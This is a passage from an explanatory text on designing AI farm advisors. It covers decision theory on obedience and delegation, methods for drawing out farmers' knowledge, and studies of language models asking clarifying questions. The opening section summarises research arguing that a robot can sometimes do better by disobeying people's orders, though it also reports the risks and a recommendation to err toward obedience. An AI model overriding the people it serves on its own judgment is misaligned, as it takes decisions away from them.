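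"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that always obeying a person is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right. Its advantage over an obedient robot is eventually largest with people who make many mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders reveal less about it.

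All this depends on the robot having the right list of features. In simulations with ten options at a time, a robot whose list left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. A robot whose list included extra features she didn't care about obeyed more than it needed to, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

A farm advisor could easily overlook some of the reasons behind a farmer's decision. If it considers only yield and price, and a farmer orders an expensive, low-yielding maize because it resists weevils in storage, the advisor will treat this sensible order as a mistake. Similarly, the app in Pethe's story recommended a spray without considering what the farmer could afford. Such an advisor does more harm the more confidently it corrects people.

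Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to test whether it is missing features that matter to the person. The robot obeys the person's first ten orders and, for each one separately, checks whether the feature weights that best explain the order would lead it to choose the same action. They almost always should, unless no set of weights could make that action the best choice. If too many orders fail the check, the robot is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In their simulations, this rule helped a robot with missing features and didn't hurt one that had them all.

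An AI farm advisor could similarly count how many of a farmer's choices make no sense to it. A single one might be a slip, such as 500 kilograms instead of 50. But if a quarter of her choices make no sense to the advisor, it has probably overlooked something and should ask her what.

The test wouldn't catch every problem, because the model treats mistakes as random slips that average out over time. For example, the Busia farmers' repeated failure to buy the fertilizer they wanted would look like a consistent preference not to buy it. Milli and colleagues accept that real people's mistakes don't fit their model, and they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

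An advisor can also take a middle course between obeying people and correcting them by narrowing their options and letting them choose. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver, Alice, with three possible routes. Without help, she picks the best route 90 percent of the time and confuses it with the second-best the other 10 percent. If a map app shows her only the best and worst routes, she always chooses correctly. An app that ranked the routes as she does when she isn't confused would show her the best two, and she would keep making the same mistake.

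So an advisor can help by making different mistakes from the person it advises. But the shortlist has to include the best option. An advisor that has misjudged what a farmer wants may drop the variety she would have chosen, and she may never find out it existed. She should be able to see what the advisor left out, and preferably why.

### When the advisor has seen a danger

The advisor often has a decisive fact about the particular case that the person doesn't know exists. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. The operator on the floor can't see the bracket, and the robot doesn't know how much she cares about speed and safety.

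A safe retrieval gains her 430, and a dangerous one loses her 840. She thinks that 30 percent of such retrievals are dangerous, so she expects to gain 49 on average and would let the robot go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the danger above about 34 percent. If she treats a request for approval as routine, she will approve it, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack collapses. Both of them wanted to avoid the collapse, and together they knew enough to prevent it.

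The remedy is for both to understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. She can then infer from the request that something is wrong, and she stops the retrieval. The robot gives a 50 percent chance that she minds the danger, so when there is one, the average gain is half of 840, minus 100 for asking, or 320. The chance of danger is 30 percent, so the arrangement gains 96 per retrieval on average.

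An advisor that asks too often loses this benefit. Suppose only 5 percent of retrievals are dangerous and the robot always asks about those. If it also asks about more than roughly 10 percent of the safe ones, a request no longer raises her estimate of the danger above 34 percent, and she will approve the dangerous retrievals along with the rest. Likewise, if a farm app ends every message by telling the farmer to check whether the advice suits her field, the reminder doesn't help her tell when she really needs to check.

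Tong's robot can only ask or act. An app that can write "the bracket is broken" or "the forecast has changed to heavy rain" doesn't need to signal danger by staying silent. It should state the relevant fact and then leave the choice to the person, because otherwise she will decide without knowing about the danger.

People also learn from the outcomes of their decisions. In the warehouse, most dangerous retrievals end in an accident, from which the operator learns what was wrong. Tong also shows that the robot can benefit from asking even when the operator will ignore its first request, provided she takes the next one seriously.

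A farmer learns from results much more slowly when bad advice only makes a poor harvest more likely. Suppose she gets a good harvest in eight seasons out of ten with sound advice and in five with unsound advice. She starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the advice is unsound for her field. If it is, Tong's formula implies that she will need between 10 and 15 seasons on average before she puts that chance above 34 percent. Her freedom to reject advice protects her much less if she takes that long to see that the advice is unsound.

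### When the two sides want different things

So far both sides have wanted the same outcome. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) considers a decision-maker who depends on a better-informed person with somewhat different aims. The decision-maker can ask that person for information and then decide, or hand over the decision. Dessein found that handing it over is better unless the conflict between their aims is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

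For example, an irrigation authority shares out a valley's water, but only the farmer knows how dry her field is. To the authority, the right amount of water for the field is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The farmer wants *b* more than the right amount, because the harm from her water use falls on farms downstream. The authority's loss is the square of the gap between the right amount and the amount she gets.

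If the authority leaves the choice to her, she always takes *b* too much, so the loss is *b*². If it decides without information, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Leaving the choice to her is better as long as *b* is below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. With *b* = 0.2, the loss is 0.04, less than half the average loss when the authority decides without information.

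If the authority asks her what the right amount is and then decides, she has a reason to exaggerate, and the authority knows it. With *b* = 0.2, she can credibly convey only whether the right amount is above or below 0.1. The authority then gives her 0.55 if she says above and 0.05 if she says below. If the right amount is exactly 0.1, she would like 0.3, which is halfway between the two, so she has no reason to lie when it is higher or lower. The average loss is about 0.061, which is better than deciding blind but worse than leaving the choice to her.

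In the planting example, talking was better than deferring because neither side had any reason to mislead the other. Here, a modest difference in aims makes deferring better. Foerster and Habermacher summarise Dessein's result as showing that decision-makers delegate to avoid losing information in communication. An advisor should ask freely when a farmer has nothing to gain by distorting her answer. But if her answer determines how much subsidised fertilizer she gets, the advisor may learn more about her needs by letting her choose freely and seeing what she does.

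Dessein found that someone who delegates a decision but keeps a right to veto it is usually worse off than if they had delegated it fully, unless the conflict of interests is extreme. A person who expects a veto has reason to adjust her request to get past it, so the advisor learns less about her field from the request.

A limit that the authority announces in advance works better. If she may take anything up to 0.8, she still takes 0.2 too much on the wetter fields. On the driest ones she takes 0.8, which is the right amount on average for those fields. The loss falls from 0.04 to about 0.029. The authority can set this limit without knowing how dry any field is, but it needs a fair idea of how far she would exceed the right amount.

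The valley in Bali also had a coordination problem, since each farmer's planting date affected the neighbours, but coordination doesn't always require a central decision-maker. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek modelled a company whose divisions each know their own conditions but also need to fit in with one another. When coordination matters more, the divisions communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to them can be best even when coordination is extremely important. The Balinese farmers' yearly meeting at the temple fits this pattern. An advisor might do more good by telling such a meeting what it knows about pests and rainfall than by collecting everyone's answers and setting the date itself.

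Dessein's calculation measures losses by the decision-maker's aims, which makes sense for an authority that answers to the farms downstream. When a decision affects only the farmer, only her aims count. If the advisor's estimate of those aims is off by 0.2, the advisor is mistaken and has no reason to limit her choice. This doesn't settle whether she also has a right to choose badly by her own standards.

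Sometimes the advisor has its own aims. A farmer whose app belongs to a pesticide seller is in the authority's position, because the seller is better informed and wants her to use a little more pesticide than she should. If she knew the bias was small, Dessein's result suggests that she might do better to let the app set the dose than to choose it herself from the app's biased advice. But she can seldom tell how large the bias is, and she has knowledge of her field that the app lacks, so she would be wiser to set a spending limit before she opens the app.

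## How can an advisor draw out what people know?

In the planting game, the advisor could learn whether a field was clay or sand just by asking. Most real farmers could also tell an advisor their soil type. They would find it harder to explain how they know when to plant, or to guess which of the things they know about a field would matter to an advisor. Agronomists, anthropologists and psychologists have developed several ways to draw out such knowledge, but none captures all of it.

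### Why a direct question often fails

People often don't know which facts an advisor needs. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) watched Americans ask AI systems about their own health, and one participant complained of having to work out "the level of information that I need to give". A farmer who asks about yellow leaves has the same trouble if she doesn't know that last week's standing water could have caused them. *Asking the right questions*, a report by Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju on a 2025 meeting of organisations that work on AI advice for farmers, warns that some farmers may not know about the problem behind their question.

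Other people know what matters but can't put it into words, like Polanyi's cyclists. Still others give a polite answer instead of a true one. In a experiment that Nicola Dell and colleagues published in 2012, people in Bangalore, India, compared two identical pieces of technology after hearing that the interviewer had developed one of them. They were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the interviewer's version, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner with a translator. People may be less polite to software, but an advisor that gives its recommendation before asking what the farmer thinks still makes it easy for her to agree.

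Better questions help least when people fear how the advisor will use their answers. Davis and colleagues note that farmers sometimes get advice from people who are also selling them something, or services from people who want their votes. A farmer in that position has good reason to keep quiet about her savings. The advisor can tell her who will see her answers, but she will believe it only if she trusts whoever runs it.

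### Conversations that probe

In March 2025, Davis and colleagues held focus groups with extension officers attending an international conference in Malawi, to explore how officers work out what a farmer needs when they know little about her. The officers said they start with greetings and small talk, and sometimes share tea or a prayer. They then ask a question, listen, and base the next question on the answer. They speak more formally to older people and leaders than to young farmers.

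A farmer who asks an agricultural officer which fertilizer is best might mention, while chatting about her children, that school fees are due the week before planting. The officer then knows to ask how much she can spend.

This approach works badly when the officer has already decided what the problem is and follows up only the answers that fit. The farmer may also hesitate to contradict an expert. Officers often approach women farmers and their husbands together, which may suit local custom but makes it awkward for a wife to correct her husband's account of the weeding.

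Designers of an AI advisor should be careful about copying what the officers said in the focus groups, because questioning people well is itself a tacit skill. Recordings of real farm visits might show officers doing useful things that none of them thought to describe.

### Maps, walks and rankings

In participatory rural appraisal, which the development scholar Robert Chambers did much to popularise in the 1980s and 1990s, villagers make the maps and lists while outsiders watch and ask questions. A session might begin with a group drawing the village on the ground with sticks and chalk. The outsiders ask about whatever looks odd, such as good land with nothing planted on it. Then a few villagers lead them on a "transect walk" across the land, often from the highest ground to the lowest, stopping wherever the soil or crop changes.

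Ranking comes later. A group might list five kinds of maize and the qualities it cares about, then score each kind on each quality by putting up to ten seeds in each square of a grid. If one of the qualities is "keeps well in the store", the advisor learns a reason for choosing one kind over another that it might never have considered.

These methods suit knowledge that is tied to a place and shared by many people. Nobody has to guess in advance what the outsider needs, because the map or the walk reminds them of it. Bystanders also correct mistakes. An AI advisor could do something similar by showing a farmer a satellite picture of her land, or by asking her to walk across it with her phone's camera on.

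The map's main weakness is that it shows only what people are willing to say in public. The anthropologist David Mosse worked on a farming project in western India in the early 1990s and found that women were often missing from such sessions. Villagers also tended to ask for whatever they thought the project could supply. A seed company's advisor should therefore expect villagers to say they need seed.

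### Asking about one past decision

Psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s to study experts such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds and can't say how. The interviewer asks for one incident in which the person's skill made a difference and listens to the whole story. The two then go through it again to build a timeline and mark each point where the person could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, expected and considered doing. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have missed.

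The method draws out some tacit skill because people who can't state a rule can often describe a case. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it in 1993 with nurses who could tell early that a premature baby had an infection. More than a third of the warning signs the nurses described were missing from the medical literature and training materials. A farmer asked "How do you decide when to plant?" is likely to give a date, but if the advisor says "Tell me about the last time you planted too early", the farmer might mention a flooded corner of the field, birds and a loan.

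But a farmer who knows that a crop failed may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. The interviews also often take an hour or two. And nobody can recall what they never noticed, so the seaweed farmers of Nusa Penida couldn't have described the effect of pod size this way.

Studying what experts do can reveal more than interviewing them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared two guides to responding to a child's mistake in mathematics. One was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert teachers. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other after reading 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. The researchers then asked people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to children's mistakes, with about 90 people in each group.

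An AI model scored the replies from 0 to 10. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The guide based on interviews cut the gap to 0.43, and the one based on conversations closed it. However, the conversation-based guide mainly did better at making replies sound caring, and was not clearly better at making them useful. A farmer's decisions also leave less of a written record than a tutor's, but an advisor could still learn something by comparing photographs of what skilled and unskilled farmers do at the same stage of a crop.

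### Three unnamed varieties on every farm

Watching and asking both depend on what farmers already do. To learn how farmers would judge something new, agronomist Jacob van Etten and colleagues developed "tricot", short for triadic comparison of technology options. Each farmer receives seed of three varieties from a larger set, without being told their names. She grows them side by side on her own land and ranks them from best to worst on qualities such as yield and taste. According to *Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* (2026), the method doesn't allow ties. She learns the names at the end.

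A typical trial might cover 12 varieties on 150 farms, with three varieties on each farm. Each variety then grows on 37 or 38 farms, but any two varieties grow together on only about seven, because the 450 comparisons are spread across 66 possible pairs. The analysis therefore also has to use indirect comparisons. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A is probably better than C, even if few farmers grew both.

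The standard model gives each variety a positive number *w*, its "worth". The probability that a farmer ranks A first, B second and C third is

*w*_A / (*w*_A + *w*_B + *w*_C) × *w*_B / (*w*_B + *w*_C).

If the worths are 3, 2 and 1, the chance is ½ × ⅔, or one in three. A computer finds the worths that make all the farmers' rankings most likely, and it can do this separately for farms with different weather. In Ghana, 1,268 farmers tested 17 kinds of sweet potato, and the newly released SARI-Janlow did especially well where the season had long dry spells and many hot days.

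One farmer's ranking is not very reliable. When Jonathan Steinke and colleagues compared farmers' assessments with breeders' in Honduras in 2017, they found that farmers' assessments were noisy but became informative when pooled. In Rwanda, tricot cost 27 percent less than a conventional on-farm trial for the same amount of information.

Testing at home matters because the maize people say they prefer at a demonstration can differ from what they plant. *Innovative approaches to integrating gender into conventional maize breeding* reports that farmers in Zimbabwe, particularly women, often didn't grow the maize they said they preferred in such evaluations.

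Rankings don't show how big a difference is, though. A farmer who ranks A above B may have harvested twice as much from A or only an extra handful, so the advisor can't tell whether A is worth a higher price. Organisers can weigh the harvest on some of the farms. Farmers can also pick only from the varieties that breeders choose. Three years after a trial in a border region of Central America, about a fifth of tricot participants were growing a variety from it, about the same share as among farmers who had chosen varieties in groups.

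### Paying people to be honest

Farmers have little reason to lie about which sweet potato grew best, but they may have a reason if their answer affects who gets a subsidy. An advisor can score people's accuracy if the truth soon comes out, but some facts, such as which fields flood in a very wet season, stay hidden for years. For these cases, economists have devised payment schemes that check people's answers against each other.

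Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed "peer prediction" in 2005. It relies on a person's own experience being evidence about what others have experienced. Suppose everyone agrees that a village is equally likely to be a wet one, where 60 percent of fields flood, or a dry one, where 20 percent do. A farmer whose field floods should think that she probably lives in a wet village, and that a random neighbour's field has a 50 percent chance of flooding. A farmer whose field stays dry should put that chance at 33 percent.

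The organiser converts each farmer's answer into the matching forecast and compares that forecast with a random neighbour's answer. The farmer gets $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. For example, if she says her field stays dry and the neighbour says his floods, the error is 0.67 and she gets 56 cents.

| What she says | Neighbour says "floods" | Neighbour says "stays dry" |
|---|---|---|
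| "Floods" | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| "Stays dry" | $0.56 | $0.89 |

If her field floods and her neighbours are honest, she can expect 75 cents for telling the truth and 72 cents for lying. If it stays dry, she can expect 78 cents for the truth and 75 cents for a lie. Either way, honesty earns her only about 3 cents more. But if the whole village agrees to say "stays dry", everyone gets 89 cents, which is more than anyone can expect from honesty.

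The organiser also has to know the probabilities beforehand. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) avoids this by asking each person a second question: what share of the others will give each answer? An answer then scores

log (share who gave it ÷ average share that people predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions. In the wet village, 60 percent say that their fields flood but the average prediction is only about 43 percent, so "floods" earns a bonus. A farmer whose field floods thinks flooding is more common than her neighbours do. She therefore expects them to underestimate it, and expects the true answer to score well.

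Some evidence suggests that this works. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told some of them that truthful answers would earn a larger donation to charity under Prelec's scheme, and this group admitted to more of the practices than the others did.

Those psychologists answered separately online, whereas villagers talk to each other and can agree on a story. Many villagers would struggle to predict percentages, and a scheme that pays one farmer according to what another says may look like a trick. A bonus of a few cents also won't outweigh a bag of subsidised fertilizer.

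Neither scheme suits knowledge that only one person has. Mat Isa, the old man who used black ants to save a mango tree, would have earned nothing extra for explaining his method, because none of his neighbours could have given the same answer. Payment may also make people less willing to help. When researchers asked 426 tricot farmers why they took part, most mentioned contributing to research, getting information or meeting experts, and few expected payment. An advisor will usually do better to ensure that a farmer loses nothing by telling the truth.

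### Whose knowledge gets heard

At a village meeting, the most confident speaker may be an older man with plenty of land. Young people and women, who do the weeding, may know that he is wrong about it and still not contradict him. Social scientists who worked on tricot trials of maize in Africa thought that women and younger farmers spoke more freely when each person judged the plots alone. Small plots also let farmers with little land take part.

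After splitting up the group, the advisor still has to work out who speaks for each household. Jones-Garcia and colleagues point out that women are less likely to hold title to land, which affects whether they can act on advice. A wife may know how a field behaves while her husband decides what to plant there. The advisor needs to hear from both, preferably separately. Jones-Garcia and colleagues also suggest labelling advice as personal, household or community advice, which would show the advisor whom else to ask.

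CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, reports that women do most of the farm work in Kenya but are 15 to 25 percent less likely than men to have access to digital climate advice. Fewer women own phones, data is expensive, and social norms limit their use of technology. An AI advisor that learned from its conversations would therefore get too little information from the women who do most of the work.

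Radio reaches people who have never used an app. Farm Radio International, a Canadian charity, runs interactive programmes in 12 African countries and receives thousands of voice messages from farmers every week, many of which go unanalysed. The charity's *Using automatic speech recognition to transcribe voice messages from African farmers* explains that transcription is expensive because a transcriber has to be fluent in both the farmer's language and English or French.

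IFPRI (2026) announced Longa, a speech recognition tool it developed with the charity. Longa works with Luganda, spoken mainly in Uganda, and Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali. It performs 10 percent better than earlier models on radio speech in Luganda. The partners plan to build it into a platform that 203 radio stations used in 2025. IFPRI's *Listening at scale* (2026) presents local radio as a guide to farmers' concerns and speech technology as a way to involve more women in agricultural advice.

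A woman who leaves a voice message doesn't have to speak in front of a meeting, though she may have to borrow her husband's phone. Voice messages also come only from people who choose to call. If 400 men and 40 women send messages about the rains, a simple count mostly reflects what the men think. An advisor could compare the women's messages with the men's before combining them, and seek out people who never call.

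### Can language models ask good questions?

Language models tend to answer when they should ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant. More than half lacked important information, such as the budget of someone who wants a laptop, but the models tested asked for it in fewer than 11 percent of those cases. Larger models were no better. The researchers blame training that rewards direct answers.

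Training can reverse this. Zhang and colleagues took complete requests, removed details, and had another model suggest several questions at each step of the conversation. They rewarded questions whose answers recovered more of the missing details and led to better final answers. The trained model asked for missing information in over 88 percent of vague requests and didn't start pestering people whose requests were complete. But they trained it with a simulated user who knew every missing detail and revealed it when asked the right question. A real user may not know the answer, such as a farmer who has never measured her field.

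Asking more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes left out part of what they wanted. On requests for information, where most of the omissions were, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about 12 percent. No other model exceeded 5 percent. Of all 609 questions the models asked, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already said.

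Asking the user a question sometimes made an agent do worse. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had figures for 2024, so the agent failed every time. It succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking. An advisor should check an answer against what it already knows, and ask the person again if the two conflict.

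Models also stop asking too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on puzzles with a known number of missing facts. In logic problems that lacked two facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They could solve the problems once they had the facts, so their difficulty was in asking for them. In medical problems, they did worse if they asked in the wrong order, even when they eventually learned everything they needed.

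In *EA-Bench* (2026), an agent was buying camping equipment, and the right order depended on whether to count sleeping pads that a friend had promised to bring. The agent decided not to count them and ordered four without asking. Other agents made the opposite mistake and asked users for facts already in their files.

Models have similar problems with farm questions. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used real exchanges between Americans and extension experts to test whether a model could tell when to ask and when to answer. The best got it right about 63 percent of the time, though these were older models such as GPT-4.1. *KrishokTech* (2026), a farm advisory system in Bengali, instead uses a fixed rule: if someone asks for a treatment without naming the crop, it asks which crop before looking anything up. That rule is dependable, but fixed rules cover only the gaps their designers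 thought of.

People will answer an AI system's questions if they notice them. In an early test by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten people preferred a system that asked several questions before answering over one that answered at once. In the next test, the system scattered its questions through long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers then put the questions in one column and the answer so far in another. In a trial with 130 people, most of whom had questions about symptoms, participants rated this version more helpful and better tailored to them than an ordinary chatbot. They were no more likely to choose it for a future question, and the study didn't measure whether the advice was better.

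AI systems can also conduct longer interviews. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI system or a trained but inexpert person. The AI system asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and drew out about 65 percent more text, but only students in the AI group skipped questions. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), about a fifth of 66 respondents complained that questions were repetitive, and about a seventh that they were superficial. The paper also warns that AI summaries may change or leave out details, so an advisor should repeat what it has understood and let the person correct it. Neither study included farmers speaking Luganda over a bad phone line.

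### Four questions before planting

Suppose an advisor's forecast puts the first good rain on Thursday, ten days earlier than usual. The advisor is about to recommend that a farmer plant her whole acre of maize as soon as the rain falls. It first asks her four questions, one at a time, because if she heard the recommendation now, she might agree out of politeness.

The advisor begins by asking her what happened in this field the last time heavy rain came early. She says that water stood on the bottom third for four days and the seed rotted, so the advisor drops that part of the field from its plan. It would have kept that part if the water had drained overnight.

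Next it asks what she would do if the first seed failed. She bought her only bag on credit and couldn't buy another. The forecast gives a one in four chance of two dry weeks after Thursday, which would kill the seedlings. She could take that risk on the whole upper field if she had a spare bag, but since she doesn't, she should hold some seed back.

Then the advisor, thinking of birds, asks what could go wrong if she planted before her neighbours. She says that everyone's goats graze freely until a date the headman sets, which is 12 days away, and that only the strip beside her house has a fence. The advisor would now plant only that strip on Thursday, and the rest of the upper field once the goats are tied up.

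Last, it asks who will do the weeding, and whether they will be free about three weeks after planting. She and her sister-in-law will do it, and both will be at home. This doesn't change the plan, but if she had been alone with a job in town, even the strip might have been too much to weed.

The advisor repeats her answers, and she corrects one, saying the water stood for three days, not four. The advisor tells her about the forecast and the risk of a dry spell, and suggests planting maize on the fenced strip on Thursday. She says she grows beans there, and asks whether Thursday would be a good day to plant those.

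## How much weight should a local judgement get?

Even after a good conversation, a farmer and her advisor may disagree about a fact. The advisor thinks 20 March is the best date to plant maize this year, and she thinks it is 30 March. How far the advisor should move towards her date depends on how large each one's errors usually are and whether they tend to make the same errors.

### The weighting formula

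Suppose the advisor's typical error is 4 days and the farmer's is 8 (both are standard deviations), and neither of them is usually early or usually late. The weight on her estimate that makes the combined error as small as possible is

(*a*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*),

where *a* is the advisor's typical error, *b* is hers, and *r* is the correlation between their errors.

If their errors are independent, *r* is 0 and her estimate gets 16/80, or 20 percent of the weight. The combined date is 22 March, with a typical error of about 3.6 days, so the advisor gains a little accuracy from someone who is only half as accurate as it is. Giving the two estimates equal weight would raise the typical error to 4.5 days, which is worse than ignoring her. The weight doesn't have to be exact, though, because any weight between zero and 40 percent beats the advisor's estimate alone.

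If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the top of the formula is 16 − 16, so her estimate gets no weight. Their errors would have this correlation if she had heard the advisor's forecast on the radio and misremembered it by about a week in either direction, in which case her date would add no information.

Independence can therefore matter more than accuracy. A neighbour's estimate also gets no weight if his typical error is only 5 days but his errors correlate with the advisor's at 0.8. The farmer with the 8-day error is more useful because she has her own way of judging the season.

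At still higher correlations, the formula gives a negative weight. With a correlation of 0.7, the farmer's late date would be a reason to plant on 18 March, because she would probably be exaggerating a mistake the advisor was also making. An advisor should hardly ever act on this, since it would need to know the correlation very precisely.

The formula applies only to questions of fact. If the farmer wants to plant late because her daughter is getting married on the 21st, she isn't giving an estimate that the advisor could average with its own. The weight also applies to one question at a time, so a farmer whose judgement deserves 20 percent on the date of the rains might deserve 90 percent on which corner of her field stays wet.

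### Twenty-five farmers

An advisor with many clients can ask all of them and average their answers. If 25 farmers each have a typical error of 8 days and err independently, the typical error of their average is 8/√25, or 1.6 days, which makes the average much more accurate than the advisor. If the farmers' errors are also independent of the advisor's, their average should get 86 percent of the weight.

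If the farmers' errors correlate with one another at 0.5, the error of their average is

8 × √((1 + 24 × 0.5)/25),

or about 5.8 days. Their share of the weight falls to 32 percent. Two farmers who erred independently would do slightly better than these 25, and adding a thousand more of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Farmers' errors might correlate because they all listen to the same forecast or all go by the same early shower, which this year turned out to be a false start to the rains. An advisor would do better to ask a few people in different valleys than everyone at one meeting, and to ask them before they have talked it over. It should also ask how each of them arrived at a planting date, because ten people who got the date from the same person count roughly as one.

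### Scoring people on questions with known answers

In practice the advisor has to estimate a farmer's typical error (8 days, say) by recording what she predicted and what happened. Her choice of planting date is hard to score, because she plants on one date and never sees what the others would have yielded. It is easier to score her predictions of things she can later observe, such as when the first soaking rain falls or which fields flood.

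One farmer's record builds up slowly. After ten seasons, two people's errors could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6 even if they are independent, so the advisor couldn't use the record to distinguish a farmer who deserves 20 percent of the weight from one who deserves none. To learn faster, the advisor can pool the records of many similar farmers or ask people questions whose answers it already has.

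Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known version of this second approach for panels of scientific experts. Each expert answers a set of test questions with a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall below her range, 45 percent between the bottom of the range and her middle estimate, 45 percent between her middle estimate and the top, and 5 percent above the range. Her accuracy score is the probability that someone whose ranges were exactly right would do at least as badly by chance.

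Three invented farmers each answered ten questions. The middle columns of the table show how many of the true answers fell in each part of their ranges.

| Farmer | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Beatrice | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Chege | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Chege's ranges are far too narrow, since they missed six answers out of ten. Anyone could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so each person also gets an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. A person's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by their informativeness score, and anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the weighted panel do best on the test questions. If the three farmers' ranges are about equally narrow overall,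 Amina gets more than five times Beatrice's weight and about 300 times Chege's.

Most experts do badly on these tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the 516 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05. An advisor that finds a farmer overconfident therefore has no reason to think her worse than a typical specialist.

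Giving good scorers more weight does seem to help. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights, but the advantage shrank on fresh questions. Cooke and colleagues tested the weights on a fifth of the questions held back from each study, and performance weights still did better in 42 of 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke, who co-wrote both papers, invented the method.

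*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's view that ten questions aren't enough to tell whether someone is calibrated. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than most farmers would be willing to make.

The problem is worse when test questions share a cause, as they often do, according to Calleo (2026) in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. If an advisor asks about last year's rainfall in ten neighbouring districts and there was a freak drought, a farmer with sensible ranges may miss all ten, and the method counts her one mistake as ten. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5 percent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried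 only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

For an advisor, though, the main limitation is that the method largely scores each person separately. A farmer who repeats the advisor's forecast will score about as well as the advisor does, and so will get a large weight despite adding no new information.

### Can she tell apart cases that look the same to the advisor?

A better test for redundancy comes from *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), which groups cases that an algorithm can't distinguish and checks whether a person's judgement predicts what happens within each group. If it does, she is contributing information that the algorithm lacks, even if she is less accurate overall.

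Suppose an advisor gives 100 fields the same 50 percent chance of flooding, asks each owner whether their field will flood, and then compares the answers with what happens. If the answers are no more accurate than the same answers shuffled at random among the fields, they add nothing to the forecast. If 80 percent are right, both for fields that flood and for fields that don't, the advisor can raise its forecast to 80 percent where the owner said yes and lower it to 20 percent where the owner said no. This reduces its average squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. Alur and colleagues prove that a gain like this is available whenever the person's answers are correlated with the outcome within such a group, and that no algorithm of the kind used to form the groups could match it.

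They tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms and three radiologists to look for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 patients (nearly 30 percent) whom all eight algorithms flagged as having a collapsed lung, the radiologists could partly separate the true cases from the false alarms.

It is less clear how much this would help. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, but also cleared 17 of the 106. Letting that radiologist overrule the algorithms would have removed 18 false alarms and added 17 missed collapsed lungs. The radiologist's judgement is informative, but whether to act on it depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to treat a healthy one.

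The radiologists saw only the X-rays, not outside facts such as how the patient was breathing, so they had some image-reading skill that the algorithms lacked. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the "true" diagnoses. This may make the three radiologists look more accurate than they were, since people with the same training probably make the same mistakes.

In another of their experiments, people guessed from photographs whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing group of guessers was right 67.3 percent of the time, and an algorithm was right 72.2 percent of the time. But the people's guesses still predicted success among photographs that the algorithm rated alike. An advisor that ignored everyone less accurate overall than itself would have lost this information.

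### Why confidence isn't enough

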